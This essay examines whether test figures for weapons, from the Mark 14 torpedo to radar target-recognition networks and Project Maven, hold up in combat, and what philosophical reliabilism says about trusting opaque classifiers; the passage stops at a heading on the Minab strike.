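| British night bombers | "A large proportion" of bombs on target | Crews' reports | One in three attacking aircraft came within 5 miles | Poor navigation, no independent check | Almost two years of war before the photographs revealed it |
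| Mark 14 torpedo | Runs at the set depth and explodes at the target | Range tests, one live test of the magnetic exploder | 10 feet too deep, early explosions, duds | Unrepresentative tests, disbelief | 8 months for depth, about 2 years for everything |
| Sparrow missile | 57% success | Tests of new missiles | 13% success | Poor upkeep, misfires, changed use | 3½ years until the review, much longer for results |
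| F-117 with guided bombs | 80% hits | Air Force records of the war | 55–80% of bombs dropped, 41–60% allowing for bombs not released | Doubtful hits, unreleased bombs | 5 years until the GAO's classified report |
| M85 bomblet | 0.74% or 1.11% duds | Acceptance firings, trial on hard gravel | About 10% at three sites | Easy test conditions, perhaps faulty explosive parts | 4 years from first known combat use to the survey |
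| Excalibur shell | Half within 2 metres, 97% reliable | Army trial with and without jamming | Over 50% hits, then under 10% | Russian jamming | Ukraine noticed within months, no fix by mid-2024 |
| British artillery | Gun settings for each range | Equations fitted to test shots | Table errors small beside other errors | Old weather data, badly located targets | A few rounds, if an observer could see them land |

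One interpretation of this record is that the test figures were poor knowledge. Commanders treated them as facts about the weapon when they only described its performance in a trial, and the people who produced them often didn't know which differences between trial and combat would matter. On this interpretation, armies managed despite their test figures, with considerable losses, so the precedent is a warning against relying on such figures.

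On another reading, a test figure was only a starting point, but a good one because users could correct it. The Mark 14's depth is the best example. Once the net tests had shown that it ran 10 feet too deep, crews set their torpedoes 10 feet shallower and got good results, although the Bureau still didn't know the cause. The older Mark 10 torpedo ran 4 feet too deep. The Bureau told the fleet in January 1942, before crews had fired many of them, and the error caused little trouble because it was predictable.

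Correcting a weapon's faults from combat results, like correcting artillery fire, depends on seeing the result and on a steady error, but someone with authority also has to believe the report. Duds in the Mark 14 torpedo met none of these conditions well until July 1943, when the submarine *Tinosa* attacked a Japanese tanker. Her crew crippled the tanker and then hit it repeatedly without an explosion. They brought home their last torpedo, and examiners found it in good condition. Tests against a cliff and steel plates then showed that the firing pin was jamming, and by January 1944 the torpedo was performing well.

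The Sparrow's failures proved hard to fix even after they were recognised. According to War on the Rocks, the Ault Report led the Navy to set up its fighter school, TOPGUN. But the missile's hit rate rose only from 8% in the early years of the war to 11% in 1972–73, according to *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, an article on the website of CSBA, a Washington defence research group. Newer versions reached 51% in 1991.

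The M85 fits the second reading worst. The British Army fired 102,802 of these bomblets in Iraq in 2003, which would have left about 760 duds at the assumed rate. A bomb disposal expert who worked there recalled two to four duds per shell, which implies between 4,000 and 8,000. The gunners could not have noticed the difference because the duds lay many kilometres away and made no sound.

Ynetnews reported that after the Lebanon survey, the manufacturer still claimed a dud rate below 1% and Israel began switching to the M85 from less reliable types. Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigns against cluster munitions and helped produce the survey, maintains in *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* that no newer submunition has disproved the survey's findings.

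The second reading is therefore convincing for a howitzer with an observer, and for a torpedo once its users had tested it themselves. It is much less convincing when the harm comes later, to people who have no contact with the battery. In April 2007 a woman in the Lebanese village of Aynata was gardening when she disturbed a buried M85, which exploded and killed her.

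## Do test figures for target-recognition software hold outside the test?

Test figures for target-recognition software hold up fairly well when new pictures resemble the test pictures, but accuracy can fall sharply when the scene or viewing angle changes. In radar tests published in November 2026, a network correctly named 97% of vehicles in the kinds of scene it had trained on but 23% in new scenes, where the same types of vehicle stood in different places. Excalibur's hit rate fell when Russian forces jammed it, but no enemy interfered with these radar tests.

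### An average over one set of pictures

A classifier's accuracy is an average over the pictures in the test, so it can mislead in the same way as the jam rate of Wood's rifle. Suppose testers took 90% of their pictures in clear weather, where the classifier is right 95% of the time, and 10% in snow, where it is right 30% of the time. The test figure would be 88.5%, but in a week of snow the software would be right 30% of the time. Testers can publish separate figures for clear weather and snow, but they can't give one for fog if they have no pictures taken in fog.

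A bigger test doesn't help show whether a figure will hold outside the test. A score of 99.1% on 3,203 pictures has a standard error of less than 0.2 percentage points, far smaller than in most missile trials, but that margin applies only to other pictures from the same source.

In the field, several things can change at once. A sensor that looks down more steeply captures the roof of a vehicle instead of its side. Bad weather hides detail from a camera, and new terrain changes the background. Crews add equipment, lose parts and use camouflage, so one tank may look unlike another of the same model. Some of these changes are meant to deceive, which makes the average test result even less informative, because an enemy who knows the software's weak spots can choose the cases it will face.

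### Ten vehicles on grass

The best-studied example is MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released it in the late 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. In the standard test, developers train their software on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below horizontal and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Modern neural networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

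Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, checked what that 99% depends on by blanking out the vehicle and leaving only a narrow frame of ground around the edge of each image. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The training and test images of each vehicle share the same ground, so the network can use the ground to identify the vehicle.

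This doesn't prove that a network shown the whole image uses the ground, since the vehicle alone is enough to score 98.5%. An experiment by Belloni and colleagues, cited by Shaya, provides better evidence. When they removed the ground from the test images, the accuracy of a classifier that scored 98% on whole images fell to 33%, almost as low as when they hid the vehicle instead (27%). Boothby's worry about software that reaches right answers for the wrong reasons therefore applies to the most widely used test in the field. Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2004, when Schumacher and colleagues began warning against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions.

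MSTAR also has harder tests, known as extended operating conditions. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes the usual ones, in which developers still train at 17 degrees but test at 30 or 45 degrees, on different versions of the same vehicle, or on images with added noise. A survey, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), found that published methods averaged 98.15% at 30 degrees and 76.32% at 45. A network described in *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) stayed above 94% at 30 degrees. It did worst on the T-72 tank, for which the training and test images also showed different individual vehicles.

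These results look reassuring up to 30 degrees, but the angle tests use only three or four types of vehicle. With three types, random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The vehicles also stand on much the same grass as before.

### Forty vehicles in five places

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset meant to replace MSTAR, which more than half of studies in the field still use. The team, at China's National University of Defense Technology, used airborne radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle at four angles and in five kinds of place. Methods that had done well on earlier data performed poorly across these changes of angle and scene.

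Shaya used the new images to separate the effect of the vehicle from that of the background. The networks trained on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, and Shaya then tested them on vehicles at a factory, in a town and in woodland. Guessing would be right about 2.5% of the time.

| What the network saw in training and testing | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
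|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle with a little ground around it | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In new scenes the network did better with most of the background hidden, so the background was causing some of its errors. But hiding it recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost, and the rest of the drop has some other cause. A strip of ground was still visible around most vehicles, and nearby walls or trees may change a vehicle's own radar image.

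Shaya also tested a network that had already learned from about 180,000 radar images, far more than the ordinary network, and it scored only 16.8% in the new scenes. On the standard tests it relied on the background even more than the ordinary network did, but its overall accuracy was about the same, so a buyer who compared the usual figures would not have noticed. Shaya tested only two networks, neither large by current standards, and did little to tune them. The best published result Shaya cites for the same change of scene and kind of image is 33.6%.

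Angle mattered nearly as much. Shaya trained networks on 230 images of each type of vehicle, taken at one or more angles, and tested them at other angles. Those trained at a single angle were right 83% to 89% of the time at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. These losses are much larger than in the MSTAR tests, probably because Shaya's networks had ten times as many types of vehicle to tell apart and few images of each.

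Another of Shaya's experiments is closer to an army's situation, because an army can photograph its own vehicles from every angle but may have only a few pictures of an enemy's newest ones. Shaya gave the network training images at the test angle for most types of vehicle but not for a few. The added images made the network worse at recognising the types that lacked them. At a gap of 45 degrees, it named those types correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at the test angle. It mostly misidentified them as one of the well-photographed types.

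### Advisers' verdicts in 2008 and 2011

Military users had run into this problem long before deep learning. The Defense Science Board's *Integrating Sensor-Collected Intelligence*, a 2008 report by a panel advising the Pentagon, reviewed attempts to recognise targets automatically in radar images. The software did well in laboratory tests but less well in the field. The board blamed a lack of realistic data for training and testing. Algorithms designed with simulated data did not perform as expected on real data.

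The board gave no accuracy figures, so its finding shows only that the drop was large enough for users to notice. It did report that one approach, which it called assisted target recognition, worked much better. The software checked known places such as airfields at intervals and pointed out changes for an analyst to look at. This task is easier because the place stays the same and a person makes the identification.

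Three years later, the situation had not improved much. Ratches's 2011 *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, written at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, judged the available performance "largely deficient compared to the requirements". The main reason was that targets were hard to find in realistic environments. Secrecy also contributed, because academics with new ideas could not get the classified data.

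### Patriot in 2003

Software can misclassify objects in war even when it isn't opaque. The American Patriot air defence system identified aircraft and missiles by rules that programmers had written. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

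A British board of inquiry found that the rules for recognising such missiles were very broad. They were based on the many types in use around the world, rather than on those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado fit the rules. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly also failed, and the battery's crew had little time to decide. Ten days later, a Patriot battery mistook a U.S. Navy F/A-18 for an incoming missile and killed its pilot.

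In 2005, another Defense Science Board panel reviewing Patriot's performance noted that allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error is likely to kill someone. If the system misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000, it would make about four such errors in the campaign, but a trial with 500 friendly flights would have a 95% chance of revealing no errors.

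Knowing the rules did help investigators afterwards, because they could say which criteria the Tornado had met and recommend tighter ones. This would have been harder with a trained classifier, although developers could have retrained it with more pictures of descending aircraft.

### Wrong, with a score of 90%

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior U.S. Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program had been trained on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its scores put its chance of being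 right at 90%.

Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the test can't show how much each contributed. The article also didn't give the number of images. The 25% figure came from a trial, though later accounts sometimes describe it as accuracy in real conditions.

The gap between the two numbers is more worrying than the low accuracy. Engineers call a classifier calibrated if about 90% of the answers it scores at 90% are right. Developers can check this on test images, but that doesn't guarantee the classifier will be calibrated on images from a new sensor. Many classifiers divide their confidence among the categories they know, so one of those categories may get a high score even if the object looks unlike anything in the training set.

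If a commander had told operators in Simpson's test to ignore any report with a score below 85%, most of the wrong answers could still have got through. That precaution would cut false alarms if the scores were calibrated.

More recent Air Force trials have involved AI that drafts plans for commanders. Breaking Defense (2025) described errors by this software, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. An officer involved said the mistakes were subtle rather than blatant, and that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The planning trial does not show whether target recognition has improved since 2021.

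### Project Maven

Project Maven has the longest public record of any military recognition software. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later extended it to satellite images and other data. The earliest accounts of its accuracy seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that, a week into its first combat trials in the Middle East, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a history of the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, says that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. According to the review, more than half of its detections were wrong even after it had begun to help them.

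Both accounts could be true. Suppose a video shows 100 people and vehicles. If the software finds 80 of them but also flags 100 rocks and bushes, someone could call it 80% accurate even though 100 of its 180 reports, or 56%, are wrong. The trials also took place in different countries.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American staff in Europe began using Maven to look for Russian forces. Manson recalls in an interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), that the software was not adapted "to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". Staff gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. By May the staff were regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine, with 267 on the busiest day, according to Kraus.

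So users could correct the software in the field, as torpedo crews corrected the Mark 14's depth. But 267 is the number of locations, and the number that turned out to be real targets is not public. Retraining also makes every earlier test figure out of date.

The best-known figures for Maven appeared in a 2024 Bloomberg report. Livingstone (2026) summarises them in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%.

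On these figures, Maven made two and a half times as many errors as the analysts and would clearly fail Cummings's standard of outperforming people. But the comparison is incomplete, because the summary doesn't separate missed targets from false alarms and gives no figure for analysts in bad weather, when people do worse too. Maven can also search far more images than analysts have time for. In one early raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

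Livingstone's article still relied on the 2024 figures in March 2026. That same month, the Pentagon made Maven an official program and pushed for its adoption across the armed forces by September. Accounts published since then suggest that new conditions are still a problem. GZERO Media (2026), introducing another interview with Manson, named algorithms that fail outside their training environment as one of the technology's limits.

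Manson also told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on board American autonomous drones, the use closest to the officer's loitering munition. Developers adapted Maven's algorithms and trained them on a huge amount of data about Chinese ships, after which the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Part of the trouble was that developers delivered algorithms late and struggled to fit them to many kinds of drone.

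### Camouflage in Ukraine

Ukrainian companies build drones that can find and follow targets with little help from an operator. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs one of them, Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open.

Matviyuk has a commercial interest in automatic targeting, which makes his low estimate more credible than a high one would be. It is still a rough impression from one developer. It also concerns missed targets, so it doesn't show how often the software picks out something that isn't a target at all. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator in order to protect civilians, and the other Ukrainian drone companies that Livingstone interviewed said they do the same. (Matviyuk did not think that AI had caused the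 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that prompted her article.)

The companies' continued use of operators is evidence, because they can watch their drones in combat every day and have strong reasons to remove the operator, whose radio link the enemy can jam. Aero Center is working towards more autonomy, but in March 2026 none of those interviewed trusted the software to strike alone.

### Right once, or right every time

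General-purpose AI models have improved greatly since 2021, and some can describe almost any photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently such models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every repeated try.

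Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with these than with text questions. The Google researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the models would probably do better on a random sample of easy questions. None of the questions tested military target recognition. The result is relevant because even the strongest models showed a gap between single-try accuracy and consistency, on tasks far easier than telling one armoured vehicle from another.

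A loitering munition's camera records the same truck in many frames. If the classifier has a 1% chance of mistaking the truck for a tank in any one frame, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in 50 frames is 39%. Designers can guard against this by requiring, for example, three matching reports in a row. The chance that any given three frames in a row would all produce the false report is one in a million. But if something about the truck causes the error, perhaps a long pipe on its roof, the same error will appear in frame after frame and the rule won't catch it. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

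### Where classifiers have held up, and what is secret

The successes came in fairly familiar conditions. Accuracy on MSTAR held up under a moderate change of angle when there were few types of vehicle and the ground stayed the same. Shaya's networks also transferred fairly well between 30 and 45 degrees, with 71% to 72% accuracy across 40 types after training at only one of those angles. Assisted recognition worked at airfields that analysts already knew. Maven became useful in Ukraine after staff retrained it on recent pictures of the enemy they were looking for, with people checking its reports.

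This fits the view that test figures are enough within limits, but the limits in these cases included the sensor, its angle, the background and the kinds of vehicle present, as well as the area and time. Manson reports that American planners might accept weaker algorithms at sea, in an area that civilian ships have had time to leave. The software would be no better at telling ships apart there, but fewer of its mistakes would involve civilians.

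All of this evidence comes from research data, officials' remarks and journalists' reports. Nobody has published an independent comparison of a classifier's output with what was actually there, like the one Bensusan-Butt produced for British bombers. According to Kraus, the Pentagon has exempted Maven from freedom-of-information requests for years. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested.

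Because of the secrecy, military software could be better or worse than the public evidence suggests. Its developers have access to classified images that academics lack, so it may cope with new scenes much better than Shaya's networks did. They may also have seen failures that reporters never heard about. Even a full combat record would be hard to interpret, because a strike often destroys the evidence of what the target was, and there is no report to check when the software misses a vehicle.

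## Does someone have to know why the weapon performs as it does?

In Shaya's radar tests, a network correctly identified 97% of vehicles in familiar scenes but 23% in new ones, and nobody could have calculated the second figure from the first. Ballisticians can calculate how a shell will perform in new conditions. Suppose a battery moves to a plateau 3,000 metres above sea level, where nobody has test-fired its howitzers. The air there is about a quarter less dense than at sea level. In the equations behind the firing table, drag is proportional to air density, so the shell has about a quarter less drag at a given speed. A program can compute the longer range before anyone fires.

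The battery's commander may be unable to do any of this. One argument against treating firing tables as a precedent is that the commander's ignorance was harmless because other people could explain the weapon's performance. The commander relied on gunners, the gunners on the staff who made the tables, and the staff on ballisticians who had studied drag. If that is why the system worked, armies never relied on test figures alone, and their practice is no precedent for doing so with a classifier.

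### Who knew what

The ballisticians could also warn people where a table would fail. They knew, for example, that their simple model got the middle of a shell's path slightly wrong, so anyone who needed to know whether a shell would narrowly clear a ridge had reason to ask them first. They also knew how to improve the model. Dickinson mentions that in 1967 the laboratories were already programming more detailed equations because they expected to need greater accuracy.

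Commanders and gunners also knew something about causes. A gunner knows that a crosswind pushes a shell sideways and that cold propellant makes it fall short. This crude knowledge is enough to catch some mistakes. If a computer told the crew to lower the barrel for a normal low-angle shot because the propellant was cold, an experienced gunner would know something was wrong. Wood, who thinks users mainly need to know when a weapon works, concedes that knowing why it works might help them learn its dos and don'ts faster.

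The developers of a classifier also know a great deal, including the sensor, the training pictures and the design of the network. But *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* points out that such models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities, while other statistical models do. In the shell's equations, one symbol stands for air density and another for wind, so a ballistician can change either and see the effect. A network has far more numbers, which training adjusts automatically, and none is labelled as a physical quantity such as barrel length.

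### A shell, a seeker and a classifier

Suppose a farmer sometimes drives past the enemy mortar on a tractor, towing a long irrigation pipe. Shells aimed at the mortar will land in the same pattern whether or not the tractor is there. The farmer may be in danger, but the officer can use the scatter and fragment data to work out the risk.

An anti-radiation missile chooses its own target, but by a simple rule. According to *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, such missiles generally lock onto the strongest radio source within the cone that their sensor covers, and can't tell a military source from a civilian one. The tractor gives off no radar signal, so the missile will ignore it. A civilian airport is another matter. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If an enemy radar sends 100 kilowatts towards the missile from 20 kilometres away, and an airport radar sends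 50 kilowatts from 10 kilometres, the airport's signal will be twice as strong when it arrives:

50/10² = 0.5, compared with 100/20² = 0.25

A planner who knows the rule can foresee this mistake without testing the missile near an airport. They can then fire from a direction that keeps the airport outside the cone, or not fire at all. Wood writes that in such a case the missiles "predictably misbehave", and blames the people who used them in the wrong place.

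Other existing weapons also use readable rules. Some anti-tank munitions track heavy vehicles by vibration, sound or radar, so a planner can guess that one might attack a bulldozer. Trials are still needed to measure how often the sensor or fuze fails. A readable rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will foresee a mistake. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people could have compared Patriot's rules for recognising missiles with the flight paths of returning aircraft, but the battery still shot down the Tornado.

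The trained classifier has no rule that a person could apply to work out whether it will report the tractor as a gun. Its 95% detection rate and its 1% false alarm rate for trucks don't show this either. Developers could photograph a similar tractor and run the picture through the software, but the result would apply only to that tractor, from that angle and in that light.

Experiments can reveal some causes of a network's performance. Shaya blanked out parts of the images and found that the network's answers depended partly on the ground around the vehicle. A commander who knew this would have reason to be wary of unfamiliar ground, much as a gunner is wary of cold propellant. But the gunner can look up how much to correct for the cold, while Shaya could not explain most of the network's drop in accuracy.

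### Trust without an explanation

Defenders of test figures can reply that a good record justifies trust even if nobody can explain it. Philosophers have developed this idea for computer simulations, which may involve more steps than any person could check. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call their version computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to give true results. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

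*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people generally take this view of machine learning without stating it. The view also fits firing tables. Nobody could have checked by hand the roughly 200,000 trajectories behind one howitzer table, so the tables were opaque too. But they were less opaque than a neural network. A ballistician could follow any one trajectory, and each step would correspond to something that happens to a shell, whereas an engineer can follow any one calculation in a network without learning anything about tanks.

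Computational reliabilism also requires more than a good score. Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability, and they expect anyone who relies on a source to have reasons to think it is sound. The firing table does better on most of the four.

| Source of reliability | Firing table | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Staff can check that the program solves the equations correctly and that the results match test shots | Developers can compare answers with labelled pictures, but have no equations for what a tank looks like |
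| Robustness, or agreement between different models | Staff can compare the simple model with a fuller one | Developers can compare several networks, but all may rely on the background |
| A history of successes and failures | Long, with observers watching many of the shots | Short, mostly secret and rarely checked against what was there |
| Expert knowledge | Ballisticians and gunners | Software engineers and image analysts |

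Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning and rejects the idea that accuracy alone is enough. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. On about 1,850 ID photos, it scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well it separated the two groups. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it was right only 48% of the time, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán still thinks they had no justification for believing its answers, because nothing connected it to what is known about crime. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and circumstances rather than facial measurements such as the distance between the eyes.

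A tank classifier is in a better position, because tracks and a gun help to make something a tank, but it is hard to know whether the software uses them. Durán also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its answers matched or came close to local doctors' best diagnoses.

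### Rare errors and high stakes

Paul Humphreys, the philosopher who defined this kind of opacity, objected that a sufficiently bad error can destroy the grounds for trust even if it barely changes the average. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) replies that people should run the program again under similar conditions. If the error doesn't recur, it may have been bad luck, and the program can still be considered reliable. If it does recur, people should find out which of their reasons for trusting the program was inadequate, incorrect or missing.

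This reply doesn't help much with a classifier that has stopped learning. It normally gives the same answer to the same picture, so almost every error will recur. Finding the faulty reason requires some idea of what caused the error. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) counts the opacity of errors among the theory's three main challenges. An investigation would also come too late for the people in a wrongly attacked vehicle.

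One of Durán's own examples shows what an explanation can add to a performance record. An Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused guidance software from the Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. The new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number larger than the software could store. An engineer could have predicted the failure without a test flight by comparing the storage limit with the new flight path, but not by looking at the software's good record.

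In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) accept that people can sometimes be justified in trusting opaque systems. They argue that the required rate of true results should rise with the moral stakes and be measured for the person and the machine together. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may take that as certain, while someone who knows the system will be more careful.

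Schmidt and Blatt also want a division of labour much like the howitzer's. Most users can't assess such a system themselves, so they should rely on independent certifiers. The certifiers need what the paper calls a construction model, which lists the system's main parts, how they interact, the problems the developers expect and what the developers have done about them. The paper's example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. Its map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer has to know not to rely on it in the same way in a contaminated laboratory.

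An army could usefully ask for a construction model of a classifier. Certifiers could learn from it, for instance, that the training pictures contained no farm machinery, but they couldn't use it to work out how the software would respond to the tractor.

Reliability also doesn't settle what to do when a person and a machine disagree. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says that a reliable process gives its users defeasible reasons, which other evidence can override. An operator who sees a tractor on the video feed has such evidence. But *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) notes that people can measure reliability at many levels, and that the comparison between person and machine may differ at each. The classifier might be more accurate than operators overall but less accurate at dusk. The overall figures would then be a reason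 to trust the software, and the dusk figures would be a reason to trust the operator.

### What people already trust without a full theory

Medicine has the same dispute. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes a "Validation View", on which doctors may use opaque software once it has passed the kind of tests required of drugs and medical devices. Its supporters point out that doctors prescribe some drugs because randomised trials have shown that they work, even though their mechanism is still unknown after decades of research.

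Holm thinks validation is not enough when doctor and patient decide together. If software recommends removing both of a patient's breasts, the patient needs to know why that is better than the alternatives. Holm allows that validation may be enough for some other decisions. The argument about shared decisions doesn't apply directly to the village, because the villagers have at least as much at stake but nobody consults them.

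Some drugs are good evidence that people can responsibly use something without knowing how it works. But drug trials have an advantage over weapon trials, because no opponent is trying to make future patients different from those in the trial.

Wood points out that soldiers also trust each other, and their dogs, on the basis of experience. But a commander's trust in soldiers doesn't rest only on their record. A commander can ask a soldier what he or she saw, and anyone who has been exhausted, frightened or dazzled by the sun has some idea of what makes a person mistake a friend for an enemy. This rough understanding of causes is of little use for a network that classifies static as an animal.

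Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that any conclusion drawn from experience might be wrong. Human science doesn't offer certainty either, so requiring full transparency from AI may hold it to an unusually high standard.

Firing tables didn't meet that standard, since they relied on fitted numbers and nobody fully explained why muzzle velocity varied from day to day. Ballisticians understood the equations well, but the equations contained those fitted numbers, so the claim that ballisticians held the explanation is only partly true.

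The equations dealt with air density separately and, for a given shell, let the drag coefficient vary only with speed relative to the speed of sound, so firings at a modest number of speeds were enough to measure it. Ballisticians also knew which changes called for new measurements. Dickinson writes that they usually measured the coefficient of a completely new shape in special firings, but could correct the old value for a slight modification. Developers of a classifier have no such rule for deciding whether repainting a tank is a slight modification.

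### Which trials does this shot resemble?

A frequency from trials is a guide to the next shot only if that shot resembles the trials in the ways that matter. Suppose that testers showed a classifier 1,000 trucks, with these invented results:

| Trucks in the trial | Number | Reported as tanks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| In snow | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| With a tall load | 60 | 3 | 5% |
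| At dusk | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The officer's munition now detects a truck with a tall load, in snow, at dusk. No truck in the trial matched all three conditions, and each row of the trial results has a different figure. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates it with an insurer who wants to know how likely a customer, Alice, is to die within a year. The insurer has no data on people exactly like Alice, and the many broader groups she belongs to have different death rates.

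*The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) argues that part of the puzzle disappears if every probability is conditional. On this view the truck has one error rate given snow, another given a tall load and so on, but no unconditional rate. The paper concedes that people still have to decide which rate to use.

Reliabilists face a similar choice, because they have to say which process has the good record. It could be "believing the classifier" or "believing the classifier about trucks in snow". *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) examines a proposal to use statistics to choose the process, and proves that the proposal either gives no definite answer or becomes trivial, with "reliable" meaning only "right this time".

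Physics lets staff predict much of a shell's performance in conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose nobody has test-fired a light shell with cold propellant into a headwind. Staff can use the equations to calculate how each condition affects the shell's flight and then combine the effects, as the coastal gunner did with eight corrections. To test every combination of just three values for each of those eight conditions, crews would need 3⁸ = 6,561 groups of shots, or 65,610 rounds at ten per group, whereas Dickinson's typical programme used 120 rounds per charge.

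The equations also show which factors to ignore. The colour of the shell and the day of the week have no effect on drag or muzzle velocity, so nobody has to test them. Roth and Tolbert cite the philosopher Wesley Salmon's ideal of a group so uniform that dividing it further would never change the frequency of the outcome. Nobody can confirm from limited data that a group meets this ideal, because there are too many possible divisions. A physical theory helps by ruling out most of them. Roth and Tolbert add that the theory must itself be tested against data, and that the data may not be enough to choose between rival theories.

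A commander therefore doesn't need the explanation, and it can be incomplete. But someone has to know which differences between the trial and the mission matter. For an anti-radiation missile, the planner can work out much of this from the missile's rule, because the important differences are in the strength and direction of the signals.

Several kinds of knowledge could help predict how a classifier will perform when conditions change. The physics of light and radar can predict how a truck's image will change in fog or from a steeper angle, but not how the network will respond to the changed image. Experiments that alter one feature at a time can measure the response, but only for features that someone has thought to test. The effects of separate changes also may not add together as they do for a shell. Snow and a tall load might each cause few errors alone but many in combination. A handler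 of the kind Wood describes might learn from long use which conditions lead the software to make errors, provided that someone discovers the errors and reports them to the handler.

Roth and Tolbert offer a statistical method for people who make many predictions. If two models pass the same checks but often disagree, developers can treat the cases where they disagree as a new group to check. Comparing both models' predictions with the truth in that group will show that at least one model is wrong, and developers can then improve it. An army could run two classifiers over a season's images and have analysts examine the disagreements.

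This should reduce errors across thousands of images. Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that it doesn't solve the problem for a single case, such as the truck in the snow, and it can't reveal mistakes that both classifiers make. The method also needs samples from the conditions in which the software will work, and an army may have very few of these at the start of a war.

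## Is misidentifying a target the same kind of error as missing it?

Both CEP and kill probability are calculated for a given aim point, so neither accounts for a wrong choice of target. Suppose a missile has a CEP of 10 metres and a school stands 90 metres from a naval base. If planners aim at the base, the CEP formula puts the chance of the missile landing at least as far away as the school at 0.5⁸¹, which is practically zero, though a guidance failure would be much more likely than that. If planners aim at the school because they think it is part of the base, half of the missiles will land within 10 metres of it, and a more accurate missile would be more likely to destroy the school.

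### The strike on Minab

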